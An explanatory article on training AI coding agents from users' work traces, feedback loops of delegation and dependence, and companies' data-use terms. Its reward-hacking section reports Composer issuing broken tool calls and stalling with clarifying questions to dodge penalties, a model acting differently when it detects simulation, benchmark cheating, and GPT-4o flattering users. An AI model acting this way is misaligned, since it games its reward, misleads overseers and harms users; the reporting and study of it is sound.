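# How AI agents learn from the work people give them, and how people come to depend on them

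## What is the loop between using agents, training them and depending on them?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a terminal, a browser or an email account, to carry out a task in several steps. Each task leaves a detailed record that the companies making agents can use to train better ones. People who hand a kind of work to an agent also practise it less and arrange their other work around the agent, and some later find it hard to go back to working without it. Both effects can feed back into use, because people have more reason to hand over work when agents are better at it and they themselves are less practised.

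### One task, from request to final code

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for its coding agent Claude Code, gives a small example. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", a file of login code. The agent runs the project's tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent reports in one sentence that it has fixed the bug.

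The manual's example ends there, but real sessions often continue. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent or pushed back against its work on half of all prompts. One user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a data field that was already available. Suppose the same happens with the login code. The developer reads the edit, sees that the agent has written its own calculation of when a login expires although the login service supplies the date, and says so in a second prompt. The agent rewrites the function. The developer then changes one more line by hand and commits the file, saving it to the project's permanent history.

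The execution trace records the request, the context, the agent's actions, the results its tools returned, its output, and what the user did next. It contains far more than the finished work. On the code-hosting site GitHub, developers submit a change as a "pull request", which contains the new code and a description. Only the agent's log contains the files it read, the commands it ran and its response to failed tests. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point this out in *AgentLogs*, a dataset of 635,886 sessions on GitHub's cloud agent platform. Those sessions average about 46 tool calls each, excluding those with empty logs.

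The user's next actions are the hardest part of the trace to capture. The log includes corrections the developer typed to the agent, but may not include lines the developer changed by hand. Baumann and colleagues needed a separate logging tool that linked each session to the commit and attributed every line to the human or the agent. They found that 59% of the code the agents produced survived into commits. These actions are useful for training because they show how the user judged the work. A company that makes both the editor and the agent therefore has an advantage, because its software is running while the user corrects the code.

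Several parties can hold a record of an agent's work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code saves file contents, command output and pasted text, including any password that a command prints, in an unencrypted transcript on the developer's own disk, and deletes it after 30 days by default. Anthropic also has its own copy. It keeps a consumer's data for five years if the consumer allows training and for 30 days otherwise, and does not train on business customers' code or prompts unless they opt in, according to its *Data usage* terms. Cursor, another coding tool, may store prompts, code and editor actions and train on them if a user has turned off "Privacy Mode", according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Anyone can read the cloud agent's logs on GitHub's public repositories, which is how Richards and colleagues collected theirs without asking the developers.

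### Delegation, reliance and dependence

Delegation means giving an agent a task, or a share of one's tasks, instead of doing the work oneself. The developer above delegated the repair but not the checking. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean relying on an AI system's recommendation in a consequential decision with little verification or comparison of alternatives. The wider sense suits this subject better because a delegated task leaves a trace however carefully it is checked.

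Reliance is a person's or organisation's settled tendency to delegate work, whether or not they could still do it alone. It becomes dependence when it is hard to reverse because they have lost the skill, staff, records or willingness to do the work. A developer who sends every login bug to an agent, but could fix one alone in an afternoon, relies on the agent. If a company sends every login bug to an agent and its last engineer who understood the login code has left, it depends on the agent. Both may use the agent equally often, so usage figures don't show whether reliance has become dependence.

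One way to tell is to undo the arrangement. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) distinguishes what a manager can reset at will, such as who does which task, from the capabilities that result from past choices. A manager can take the agent away quickly, but doing so "does not immediately restore a skill".

### Four links and two loops

Delegating tasks to an agent produces traces, but not every task yields one that helps the agent's maker train it. Privacy settings and commercial terms keep many traces out of the maker's training data, and many of the others repeat what the maker already has.

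Traces can improve agents. Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into reward signals, which are scores for good or bad behavior that are used in training, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that in a live comparison, the updated model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement in a simpler product, a tool at the Chinese technology company Tencent that suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. The team trained the tool on the code that developers ended up with, and the share of suggestions developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. The main training set stayed at 50,000 examples while the team improved how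 it selected and cleaned them, so the rise is good evidence that such records are useful but weak evidence about how much more the tool would improve with further use.

People may delegate more to agents as the agents improve. Dong and colleagues assert this link without measuring it, and the usage figures are mixed. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, the share in which the agent wrote practically all the committed code rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% some months later. But Richards and colleagues counted about 3,000 sessions a day on GitHub's cloud platform in early April 2026 and about 840 by September, even though models improved a good deal over those months. Developers may have moved to other agents, in which case delegation could have risen overall while sessions on this platform fell.

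Finally, delegation can weaken people's ability or willingness to work without the agent, though the effect can also go the other way. Heydari notes that delegating can give people less practice at doing a task while making them better at supervising it.

These links form two loops that share only one step, delegation. In the improvement loop, people delegate work to an agent, the traces of that work are used to improve the agent, and people then delegate more to it. In the dependence loop, people who delegate work practice it less, lose skill, and so find delegation more attractive.

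Either loop can run without the other. A company whose contract forbids training on its data adds nothing to the improvement loop, but its programmers can still lose practice. An expert who lets the maker train on everything, and who corrects the agent line by line, feeds the improvement loop and may stay as capable as before. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a learner who delegates more whenever the AI's work looks better than the learner's own. The AI's ability stays constant, but the learner can still slide towards delegating everything, because the AI looks better by comparison as the learner's skill falls. In this model, the loop works "through human skill and reliance rather than model retraining".

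When both loops run, they affect each other. Huang and Vishnoi's learner ends up with low skill from a wider range of starting points when the AI is more capable, so improving the agent can speed up dependence. Dependence could also make the traces worse training data. Dong and colleagues treat the code a user finally leaves in place as the right answer, on the grounds that professionals are responsible for the result and will correct it. They concede that the final code is sometimes only a developer's temporary compromise. Users who can no longer spot mistakes would leave more of them in place, and the next version of the agent would learn from them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno raise the broader worry that models learn from records of human behaviour, some of which models have already shaped. Filtering machine-written text out of the training data does not solve this, because the people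 themselves have changed.

### When a loop compounds

Whether a closed loop produces runaway growth depends on how much of an initial push comes back after one trip around the loop, which engineers call the loop gain. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that usable traces rise 0.5% for each 1% more delegation, that the agent's quality rises 0.1% for each 1% more traces, and that delegation rises 1.5% for each 1% more quality. The gain is the product of the three:

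0.5 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.075

If something outside the loop, such as a price cut, raises delegation by 10%, traces rise 5%, quality rises 0.5%, and delegation rises by a further 0.75%. That further rise passes through the loop again and adds about 0.06%, and the next pass adds almost nothing. For a gain G below 1, the total increase is the initial increase divided by (1 − G), which here is 10% ÷ 0.925, or about 10.8%. The loop therefore adds less than one percentage point.

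With a gain of 0.5, the same push would end at 20%, and with 0.9, at 100%. Growth continues without limit only if the gain reaches 1, because each trip around the loop then adds at least as much as the one before. If the other two numbers stayed the same, reaching a gain of 1 would require quality to rise 1.33% for each 1% more traces, more than thirteen times the assumed response.

The gain can also change over time. If each additional trace teaches the agent less than the one before, the gain falls as traces accumulate, and a loop that starts out explosive settles down. With the same gain, shorter trips around the loop bring the process to the same end point sooner, so a maker that retrains every five hours gets there before one that retrains twice a year. Delegation can keep climbing year after year even with a gain far below 1, if better chips, new training methods or lower prices keep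 pushing it up. A chart in which use and quality rise together is therefore poor evidence of a strong loop.

The dependence loop has its own gain, which adds to the training loop's when both act on the same people, because both loops run through delegation. If the dependence loop had a gain of 0.3 (again an invented figure), the combined gain would be 0.375 and the 10% rise would end at 16%. The combined gain could in principle exceed 1 even if each loop's effect would die out alone.

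### Where the idea comes from

In business, a "flywheel" is a cycle in which a company's growth provides the means for more growth. Dong and colleagues apply the word to agents. They argue that a model that handles a firm's peculiar code well attracts more professional users, whose corrections improve it further, creating a "Strategic Moat" against competitors.

The technical side of the idea draws heavily on *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), by the reinforcement-learning researchers Silver and Sutton. They argue that imitating people cannot take AI far beyond human ability, and that the supply of human text good enough to improve a strong model is running out. They think agents should learn mostly from experience, meaning data an agent generates by acting in its environment. This data improves as the agent does, while a fixed dataset becomes less useful. They also want rewards to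 be based on an action's consequences rather than an expert's opinion of it beforehand. For example, a tutoring agent might learn from exam results and a health agent from resting heart rate. Users can also provide this feedback, since someone who has eaten a cake and reports how it tasted gives a better signal than an expert who judged the recipe.

The essay's main example, though, is a system that learned without customers. AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with proof-checking software. An agent can evidently gather experience on a vast scale without anyone delegating work to it. The essay makes a strong case for training on experience in general, but a weaker one for the claim that the company with the most users will have the best agent.

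### Two disagreements

Published accounts disagree about how much learning from real use improves agents. Dong and colleagues expect it to become the main barrier to entry for competitors. Their own evidence comes from code completion with a model of 6.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a weak model has more to gain from correction than a strong one. Jackson and colleagues, who have a strong commercial incentive to praise real usage data, write that coding models learn mainly in simulated environments and that this has worked very well. They think simulations are poor at reproducing the person giving the instructions. The value of real use therefore depends on how much of an agent's remaining weakness lies in understanding its users, rather than in skills it could practise against a test suite without them.

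People also disagree about whether reliance is a harm or a sensible choice. Huang and Vishnoi show how a learner can do better with AI at first but worse in the long run than without it, even though each step looked reasonable at the time. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry that independent judgement will erode, but they deny that delegation is necessarily harmful. It can bring expertise to people who could never afford a professional. Most existing studies measure what people say they do or intend to do, so nobody yet knows how common uncritical delegation is. In any given case, they would ask what the person would have done otherwise. Losing a skill matters little to someone who will never need it again, but it matters more to someone who will need it when the agent fails or to notice when the agent is wrong.

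## How are records of agents' work turned into better agents?

An agent that only imitates its own old sessions learns very little from them. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, using sessions from the coding agent OpenHands. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to reproduce 3,673 randomly chosen pieces of real work. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of 500 tasks built from real bug reports on GitHub, the model solved 233 tasks before the training and 231 after it.

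### Why a raw trace teaches so little

Traces contain many mistakes. In the login example, the trace includes the agent's unwanted calculation of the expiry date as well as the version the developer asked for, and a model trained to imitate the whole trace learns both. Traces are also long. Wang and colleagues cut theirs into segments, each running from one user request to the point where the agent signals that it has finished, and the average segment was still 38,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

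A trace also doesn't include a judgment of whether the work was good. On a benchmark, a test suite provides that judgment, but in real use passing the tests isn't enough. All three login tests passed after the agent's first edit, but the developer still wanted the code changed. The Qwen Team (2026), which builds Alibaba's language models, argues in *The Verification Horizon* that tests, checklists and AI judges can only approximate what a person wanted. People often can't state all their expectations until they see work that violates one.

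Evidence that an agent succeeded tends to come late or never. Wang and colleagues knew whether a project had merged the agent's code for only 6% of segments, and how much of that code survived into the final version for only 4%. A merge is also ambiguous evidence, because one pull request can contain work from several conversations, and the developer may have fixed the agent's code before submitting it.

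Even a reliable score for a whole task doesn't show which steps helped or hurt. Engineers call this the credit assignment problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error and carries on. The mistake is one of hundreds of tool calls, so it hardly affects the final score, and training barely discourages it.

Companies also use these records in bulk. The training data for Grok 4.5, a general model that Cursor built with SpaceXAI, included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data" on how developers and agents work with code, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. Cursor has not published how much of the model's ability came from this data. This would be hard to measure because the training data accidentally included an old copy of Cursor's code, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, the company's in-house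 test.

### Learning from corrections

Echo, the method behind Tencent's code-completion tool, treats the code a developer ends up with as the right answer. Dong and colleagues describe each example with three symbols. C0 is the context, the code before and after the cursor when the tool makes a suggestion. C1 is the suggestion, and CN is the code the developer leaves in that spot after accepting, editing or ignoring it.

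Suppose the developer's cursor is on an empty line in the login file, between a line that looks up the user's account and a line that returns the result. The tool suggests code that sets the expiry date to an hour from now (C1). The developer rejects it, types a line that reads the date from the login service (CN), and opens another file.

Developers don't mark that line as finished, so Echo has to infer when it is. As the developer types, the editor sends the tool a steady stream of requests, each containing the current text around the cursor. Echo uses the text before and after the original cursor position as two anchors and looks for them in later requests. While both anchors are still in the file and the cursor is between them, the developer is presumably still filling the gap. When the developer moves to a different file, or changes or deletes an anchor, Echo treats the gap as finished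 and keeps the text between the anchors.

The result is often too long for a suggestion, since the developer may have written ten lines when one would have been useful at the time. A larger language model therefore trims it to the next logical piece, such as a single line or function call, with instructions not to change the logic. Another automatic check discards contradictory examples, such as those where the developer was only deleting text but the extracted answer contains new code. Filters remove broken syntax, passwords and personal data.

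For every ten training examples with code, the team also keeps one in which the right answer is to suggest nothing, because a higher share made the tool suggest code too rarely. The team cuts back on trivial snippets, such as closing brackets, and on very long passages. It favors medium-length blocks, where it found the model had the most left to learn.

Training then minimizes the usual loss for imitation, summed over the tokens of the trimmed CN:

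L = −Σ log P(next token of CN | code before the gap, code after the gap, earlier tokens of CN)

The loss is small when the model gives the developer's code a high probability. For four tokens, the loss is about 2.8 if the model gives each a probability of 0.5, and about 0.4 if it gives each a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the loss.

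C1 does not appear in this formula, so the loss on the login line would be the same if the tool had suggested nothing and the developer had typed the line unaided. Dong and colleagues argue that a correction teaches more than a standalone piece of code because it shows the limits of what the model knows, but Echo as built learns from finished human code in its working context. The tool is mainly a convenient way to collect that code.

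The training produced a better tool. Acceptance rose by ten points in five months at Tencent Cloud, and the improvement was larger among external users, whose projects and coding styles were different. The Echo model's acceptance rate among these users reached 37.55%, against 25.01% for the model trained on conventional data. Evidently, the training also helped people who had not supplied the data. This is across-user learning, in which a company pools many customers' data to improve the product for all of them.

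The acceptance rate probably overstates the improvement, though. Over the same five months at Tencent Cloud, the tool's share of all code rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Part of the training teaches the model when not to make a suggestion, and withholding its worst suggestions raises the acceptance rate without producing any more code. Dong and colleagues don't separate this effect from improvement in the suggestions themselves.

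With the main training set fixed at 50,000 examples, the five-month gain came from better extraction, trimming, filtering and mixing. The team had plenty of examples to choose from. Its 10,000 daily users sent an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day, so the training set was equal to less than 2% of one day's requests. Many of those requests were for the same gap a few keystrokes apart, so there were fewer distinct examples, but still more than enough.

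Dong and colleagues tested the effect of data volume separately. They trained on between 30,000 and 200,000 Python examples and measured the output with BLEU, a score for how closely a text's wording matches a reference. Apart from some outliers, scores rose with the amount of data and had not leveled off at 200,000. The team concludes that it can keep improving the model simply by accumulating more interactions. An offline test in one programming language is weak support for that conclusion, especially since BLEU doesn't measure whether code works and the largest training set was only about 7% of a day's requests. The result makes it likely that a few hundred thousand good examples are better than a few tens of thousands, but it provides little guidance about the benefit of adding more once a model has had a million.

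Echo handles one suggestion at a time, and Dong and colleagues leave multi-step agents to future research. The Qwen Team has trained such agents, using signals extracted from what users of coding agents wrote and did in response to the agents' work. It reports gains on five internal benchmarks, including one of 13.3 percentage points. Outsiders can't run those benchmarks, but the result suggests that user responses can help improve multi-step agents, not just autocomplete.

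### Reinforcement learning on live use

Reinforcement learning needs only a score, whereas imitation needs a right answer to copy. The model acts and receives a score, called a reward, and training makes the actions that preceded good rewards more likely and those that preceded bad ones less likely. Cursor trains its Composer model this way while customers are using it, a method it described in March 2026. SpaceX completed a $60 billion purchase of the company in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

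Jackson and colleagues describe a five-hour cycle that begins when Cursor releases a version of Composer. The editor records how users respond, within the limits of their privacy settings. Once Cursor has billions of tokens of these interactions, it converts the responses into rewards, uses them to adjust the model's weights, and runs tests on the new version, including CursorBench. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new version and the cycle starts again.

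The speed helps keep the data "on-policy", meaning that the version of the model being updated is the one that produced the data. Suppose the old version asks a clarifying question in 10% of sessions and the current one in 40%. The old version's records contain too few questions to show reliably how people react to the new one's questions. Engineers can compensate by counting each recorded question four times, but then a few unusual sessions can sway the result. Jackson and colleagues write that the signal is noisy even with on-policy data, so they need large batches to make progress. With older data, they would also be more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

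Simulated training has a big advantage over learning from real users' sessions because the company can run the same task many times. In the Sequoia Capital podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a simulation might give the model 16 or 128 attempts at one prompt. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and each success scores 1, the average is 0.25. Training can then reward the four successes for beating the average and penalize the other twelve. A real user's session provides only one attempt, and if it goes badly, the session doesn't show whether the model did poor work or the task was hopeless.

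Live training is also wasteful and somewhat risky. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, says in the same conversation that Cursor's chips sit idle for long stretches while the company waits for on-policy data. In simulation, it can run training and new attempts side by side and tolerate slightly stale results. A strange answer in live training gives a customer a bad experience with the product, whereas in simulation it only wastes some computing time. Cassano adds that people won't use a bad model or give feedback on it, so live training can only refine a model that is already good. Cursor teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation first, and Dzhulgakov calls the live stage the "cherry on top".

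Cursor measured what that stage adds in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions at the same time. Delays fell by 10.3%, persistent edits rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, and only a company with many users could have detected them.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that 60% of edits normally persist (Cursor hasn't published the actual figure) and that the 2.28% is a relative gain, which would bring the rate to about 61.4%. A standard test that has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, needs this many sessions for each version:

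n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.600 × 0.400 + 0.614 × 0.386) ÷ 0.0137² ≈ 20,000

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two error rates. The middle term measures how much a yes-or-no outcome varies by chance, and 0.0137 is the difference to detect. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many sessions. Cursor's figures don't make clear whether it meant percentage points; if it did, about 7,200 sessions would be enough. The calculation assumes that each session has one edit and that sessions are unrelated. Real sessions come in clusters from the same people, so the true requirement is higher.

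Training also needs a lot of data. Cursor collects billions of tokens in each cycle, and a billion tokens would be roughly 26,000 pieces of work if each were as long as the average OpenHands segment, which is 38,000 tokens. A company with a few hundred customers could copy Echo's approach on a small scale but could not run Cursor's. That may or may not protect the larger company from its rivals.

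Cursor uses users' responses both to reward the model and to judge it in A/B tests, a weakness that more users would not fix. Whether users keep the model's code is a sensible measure, but people also keep bad code when they haven't noticed that it is bad. Cursor has published no independent check of whether the updated model wrote better code.

As tasks get longer, feedback will become rarer. Composer's users typically responded within an hour of an edit, and Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return for input only every few hours. They think this feedback will be clearer because users will be judging finished work. But each response will cover many more steps, which makes credit assignment harder.

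Cursor used a partial remedy in training Composer 2.5. Engineers insert a short hint into the text the model is reading, at the point in a session where it went wrong. If the model called a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint reminds it which tools are available. With the hint, the model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Cursor then trains the model to move toward those probabilities without the hint, for that one step only. Cursor writes these hints itself, but users often write something similar. The developer who said that the login service already supplies the expiry date pointed out both the mistake and how to fix it.

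### Critics that judge unlabeled work

Wang and colleagues had about 152,000 segments of real use to learn from, but survival scores for only 5,349 of them. A segment's survival score is the fraction of the lines its commits added or changed that are still there in the final merged version. To estimate outcomes for the other segments, they trained a second model, a critic, which reads a trace and predicts whether the work succeeded.

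To use the other 96% of segments, they listed 24 features that an observer could spot in the trace itself. Thirteen concern the agent's conduct, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating an action that has already failed. Nine concern the user's reaction, including corrections, signs of frustration and requests to undo the work. The remaining two cover technical faults such as network trouble. OpenAI's o3 model marked the features on every segment without being shown whether the code had survived. They then trained the critic, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to predict the features on all segments and success on the few where the outcome was known. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

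The features help predict real outcomes, though less well than they predict benchmark results. When a user asked the agent to remove or revert something, the chance that the code survived was 13 percentage points lower. Success on benchmarks was 15 to 21 points lower when work was incomplete or tested too little, but most effects in real use were smaller and less certain.

A critic can help an agent without changing it, by choosing among the agent's attempts at a task. Wang and colleagues took eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5, and looked at the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed. The success rate was 57.9% when choosing at random, 63.6% with a critic trained on survival alone, without the 24 features, and 73.8% with the full critic. All eight attempts had the same result on the other 352 tasks, so the gain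 over the whole benchmark is closer to 5 points than 16. The critic can also save computing by letting the agent stop at the first attempt that scores above a threshold. This took 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight and kept most of the accuracy.

Critics that Wang and colleagues trained only on benchmark tasks were no use for predicting real outcomes. Given one success and one failure from real use, they ranked the success higher 45% to 48% of the time, depending on the measure of success, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best critic trained on real use reached 69%. Real traces evidently contain information about what users keep that test suites don't provide. But 69% is still far from dependable, and performance is sensitive to what the critic is trained to predict. When the team trained it to predict the exact survival score instead of a yes-or-no outcome, its choices on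 SWE-bench were worse than random.

The critic helped only a little when used to select training data. The same 30-billion-parameter model that gained nothing from random traces solved 239 tasks after training on the segments the critic rated highest, six more than before. A difference that small could easily be luck. Training on an equal number of segments whose code had survived in full brought the total to 252. That gain is more convincing, and it suggests that a record of what the user kept is still more useful for selecting training data than a model's prediction.

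### Skills instead of new weights

An agent can also improve while its model stays the same. *Improving Agents is a Data Mining Problem* (Trivedy, 2026) lists three places to put what a company learns from traces: the model's weights, a store of memories, and the "harness", the software that gives the model its instructions and tools. Trivedy's company, LangChain, sells software for analyzing traces, so it has a commercial interest in this view. It reports a 13.7% gain on Terminal Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, from changing only the harness.

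After the login repair, a memory might record that the login service supplies expiry dates. A workflow might list, in order, the commands for running the project's tests. A skill is a set of written instructions for a kind of situation, and might include checking whether a service already provides a value before writing code to calculate it. The agent retrieves these notes when they seem relevant and reads them along with the user's request.

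*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes VibeTrace, a system that writes such skills from traces and user feedback. It displays the agent's work as a diagram, and the user can go back to any step, give a correction and let the agent continue from there on a new branch. A language model then judges whether the episode contains a reusable, informative and safe lesson. If so, the system compares the abandoned branch with the corrected one and writes down when the lesson applies, what to do differently and how to proceed. It can add a new skill, revise or merge existing ones, or delete obsolete ones. The system accepts a change only if another check finds that it seems correct, reusable and likely to save tokens, time and tool calls.

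Yan and colleagues let the system build up skills over 30 SWE-bench tasks, froze them, and ran the agent five times on each of 20 related tasks. The pass rate rose from 65% to 68%, which is three more successes in 100 runs and could be chance. Efficiency improved more, with the agent reading 23% fewer input tokens, costing 15.5% less and finishing 14.5% sooner, although token use varied a lot from run to run. Skills written from traces without any feedback left the pass rate at 65% and cut costs by about 6.5%.

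The feedback in that experiment was automated. The benchmark's checker decided whether each attempt had worked, and after a failure the system gave the agent a stock instruction to look for the root cause and avoid broad changes. Real users could give better feedback, since they can point to the actual mistake, or worse feedback, since they can misjudge whether an attempt worked. The trial shows that written skills can make an agent cheaper to run on similar tasks, but it is too small to show that they make the agent more capable.

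Skills of this kind mostly produce within-user learning, in which an agent improves for one customer from that customer's own past use. They need far less data than new weights do, and a single correction can be enough. People can also read, edit and delete them, which nobody can do with a change spread over billions of weights. But the model that has to follow them limits how much they can help. Trivedy finds that changes to prompts and tools are enough for most teams, but that the gains eventually stop and retraining then makes sense.

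### When the reward signal misleads

A model in training will exploit any gap between the reward and what its makers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Composer's live training.

Cursor's model Composer sometimes produced invalid tool calls, and Cursor originally discarded those examples from training. The model then learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. An honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while a discarded example in effect scores zero, so the model did better by issuing a broken call. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures.

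The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and the model could not lose points for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. A good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward would have made the model stop. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have collapsed. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring how often Composer made edits, and changed the reward to stabilize the rate. Tracking the share of edits that persisted might not have revealed the problem. That share might even have risen, since safe edits are more likely to survive.

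Cursor responds to the worry about reward hacking by arguing that live use also makes cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users object when they don't get what they need, so each attempted hack becomes "a bug report" for the training system. This argument has some merit. In simulated tasks that required Composer 2.5 to rebuild a deleted feature, with no user to object, the model once recovered a missing function's details from a leftover cache file and once decompiled a program to reconstruct the code it needed. Cassano also says that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation and behaves differently there.

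Still, developers can also look for cheating in simulations and reduce it. Cursor found those two tricks with monitoring software. The Qwen Team added a check on task quality and a monitor on the agent's conduct. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks its model solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The team doesn't consider the problem solved. It argues that any fixed reward stops working as the model improves, so the checks have to improve too.

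Cursor's reply also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. Cursor noticed the clarifying questions because it was watching a separate metric, and its account mentions no complaints. Users can expose only the faults they notice and dislike, and they will notice fewer if they check the work less.

Users sometimes like a model's faults. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI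 went ahead because its standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

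## Whose work is recorded for training, and on what terms?

Companies that make AI agents can usually train on work from personal accounts unless the user objects, but they need a business's agreement before training on its work. Businesses do much of the skilled work that an agent could learn from, so some of these companies look instead to their own employees and to professionals they pay by the hour.

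### What customers agree to

OpenAI trains on the conversations of people with Free, Plus and Pro accounts unless they opt out, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. It may also train on what individuals do with Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if users who have opted out give an answer a thumbs up or down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Codex also has a separate setting for training on "full environments", which doesn't change when the user opts out in ChatGPT.

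Anthropic requires its individual users to choose whether their chats and coding sessions can be used for training. New users choose when they sign up. Existing users had until October 8, 2025 to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*.

If the user agrees, Anthropic may train on the whole conversation and on data from Claude for Chrome, its browser tool. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company excludes raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copies it into the conversation. A trace used for training may therefore lack some of the documents the agent worked from. If the user refuses, Anthropic may still train on conversations the user rates, and it may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models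 that enforce its rules.

| Company | Individual accounts | Business accounts | How long it keeps the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless the user opts out | Trains only if the organization opts in | Removes chats within 30 days of the user deleting them, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic | Trains if the user allows it | Trains only if the organization opts in | Five years for individuals who allow training; otherwise 30 days as standard |
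| GitHub Copilot | Trains unless the user opts out | Does not train | The announcement gives no period |

Cursor, as noted earlier, leaves the choice to its Privacy Mode setting.

### GitHub's change of default

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, moved its coding assistant Copilot to an opt-out system on April 24, 2026. It announced the change on March 25 in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026). The change applies to the individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+), not to Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise. Anyone who had already told GitHub not to collect data for product improvement stayed opted out.

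The data covers much of what an execution trace contains. GitHub lists the user's prompts, the suggestions the user accepted or modified, the code around the cursor, file names, the project's structure, how the user navigates it, and ratings. GitHub may share this data with Microsoft but not with outside model makers. It does not train on private code "at rest", meaning code that is only stored on its servers, but it can train on code that Copilot processes while someone uses Copilot on a private project.

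GitHub justifies the change by its experience with Microsoft staff. Its first models learned from public code and hand-written samples. In the year before the announcement, it began adding records of Microsoft employees using Copilot. It says this led to "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates in several programming languages. It plans to add records from GitHub employees too.

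GitHub gives no figures for these gains, and an acceptance rate can rise just because a tool makes fewer bad suggestions, as may have happened at Tencent. The evidence also comes from professional developers at a very large company. Their work is probably more like that of the business customers GitHub leaves out than that of students and hobbyists on a free plan. GitHub's argument that individual users will help its models with a wider range of tasks is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from Microsoft's records.

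Leaving out business accounts reduces the variety of the data agent makers collect more than its volume. Cursor still collects billions of tokens every few hours. But by default, the makers miss work inside large private systems, such as a bank's payment code or a hospital's billing procedures, where mistakes are expensive and public examples are rare.

Some of this work is still used for training because companies can opt in, for instance through Anthropic's Development Partner Program. Under Anthropic's *Data policies*, an administrator makes that decision for the whole organization, so the people whose sessions Anthropic trains on may have had no say.

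Company work can also end up in training data when employees use personal accounts. GitHub tries to prevent this by excluding any project that an enterprise owns, whichever plan the developer has, but the rule doesn't help if the developer copies the code into a project of their own. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* forbids staff to use personal Copilot plans on university code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. Nobody outside the agent makers can easily tell how much business work is collected through personal accounts.

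### The people who read the prompts

Training on conversations can involve people reading them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the technology news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to review real ChatGPT prompts. Cox had seen leaked instruction guides, internal messages, the rating system and some of the prompts.

A reviewer reads a user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation, summarizes what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticizes several of ChatGPT's answers. Some of the guidance aims to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Reviewers can therefore correct a fault that users' own ratings had encouraged in the GPT-4o update, since reviewers have less reason than the user to enjoy the flattery.

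The reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI filters the conversations to remove personal information, though it admits that the filter misses some. Reviewers sometimes also see a summary of the user's past requests, which in some cases includes where the user may live. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the contents secret.

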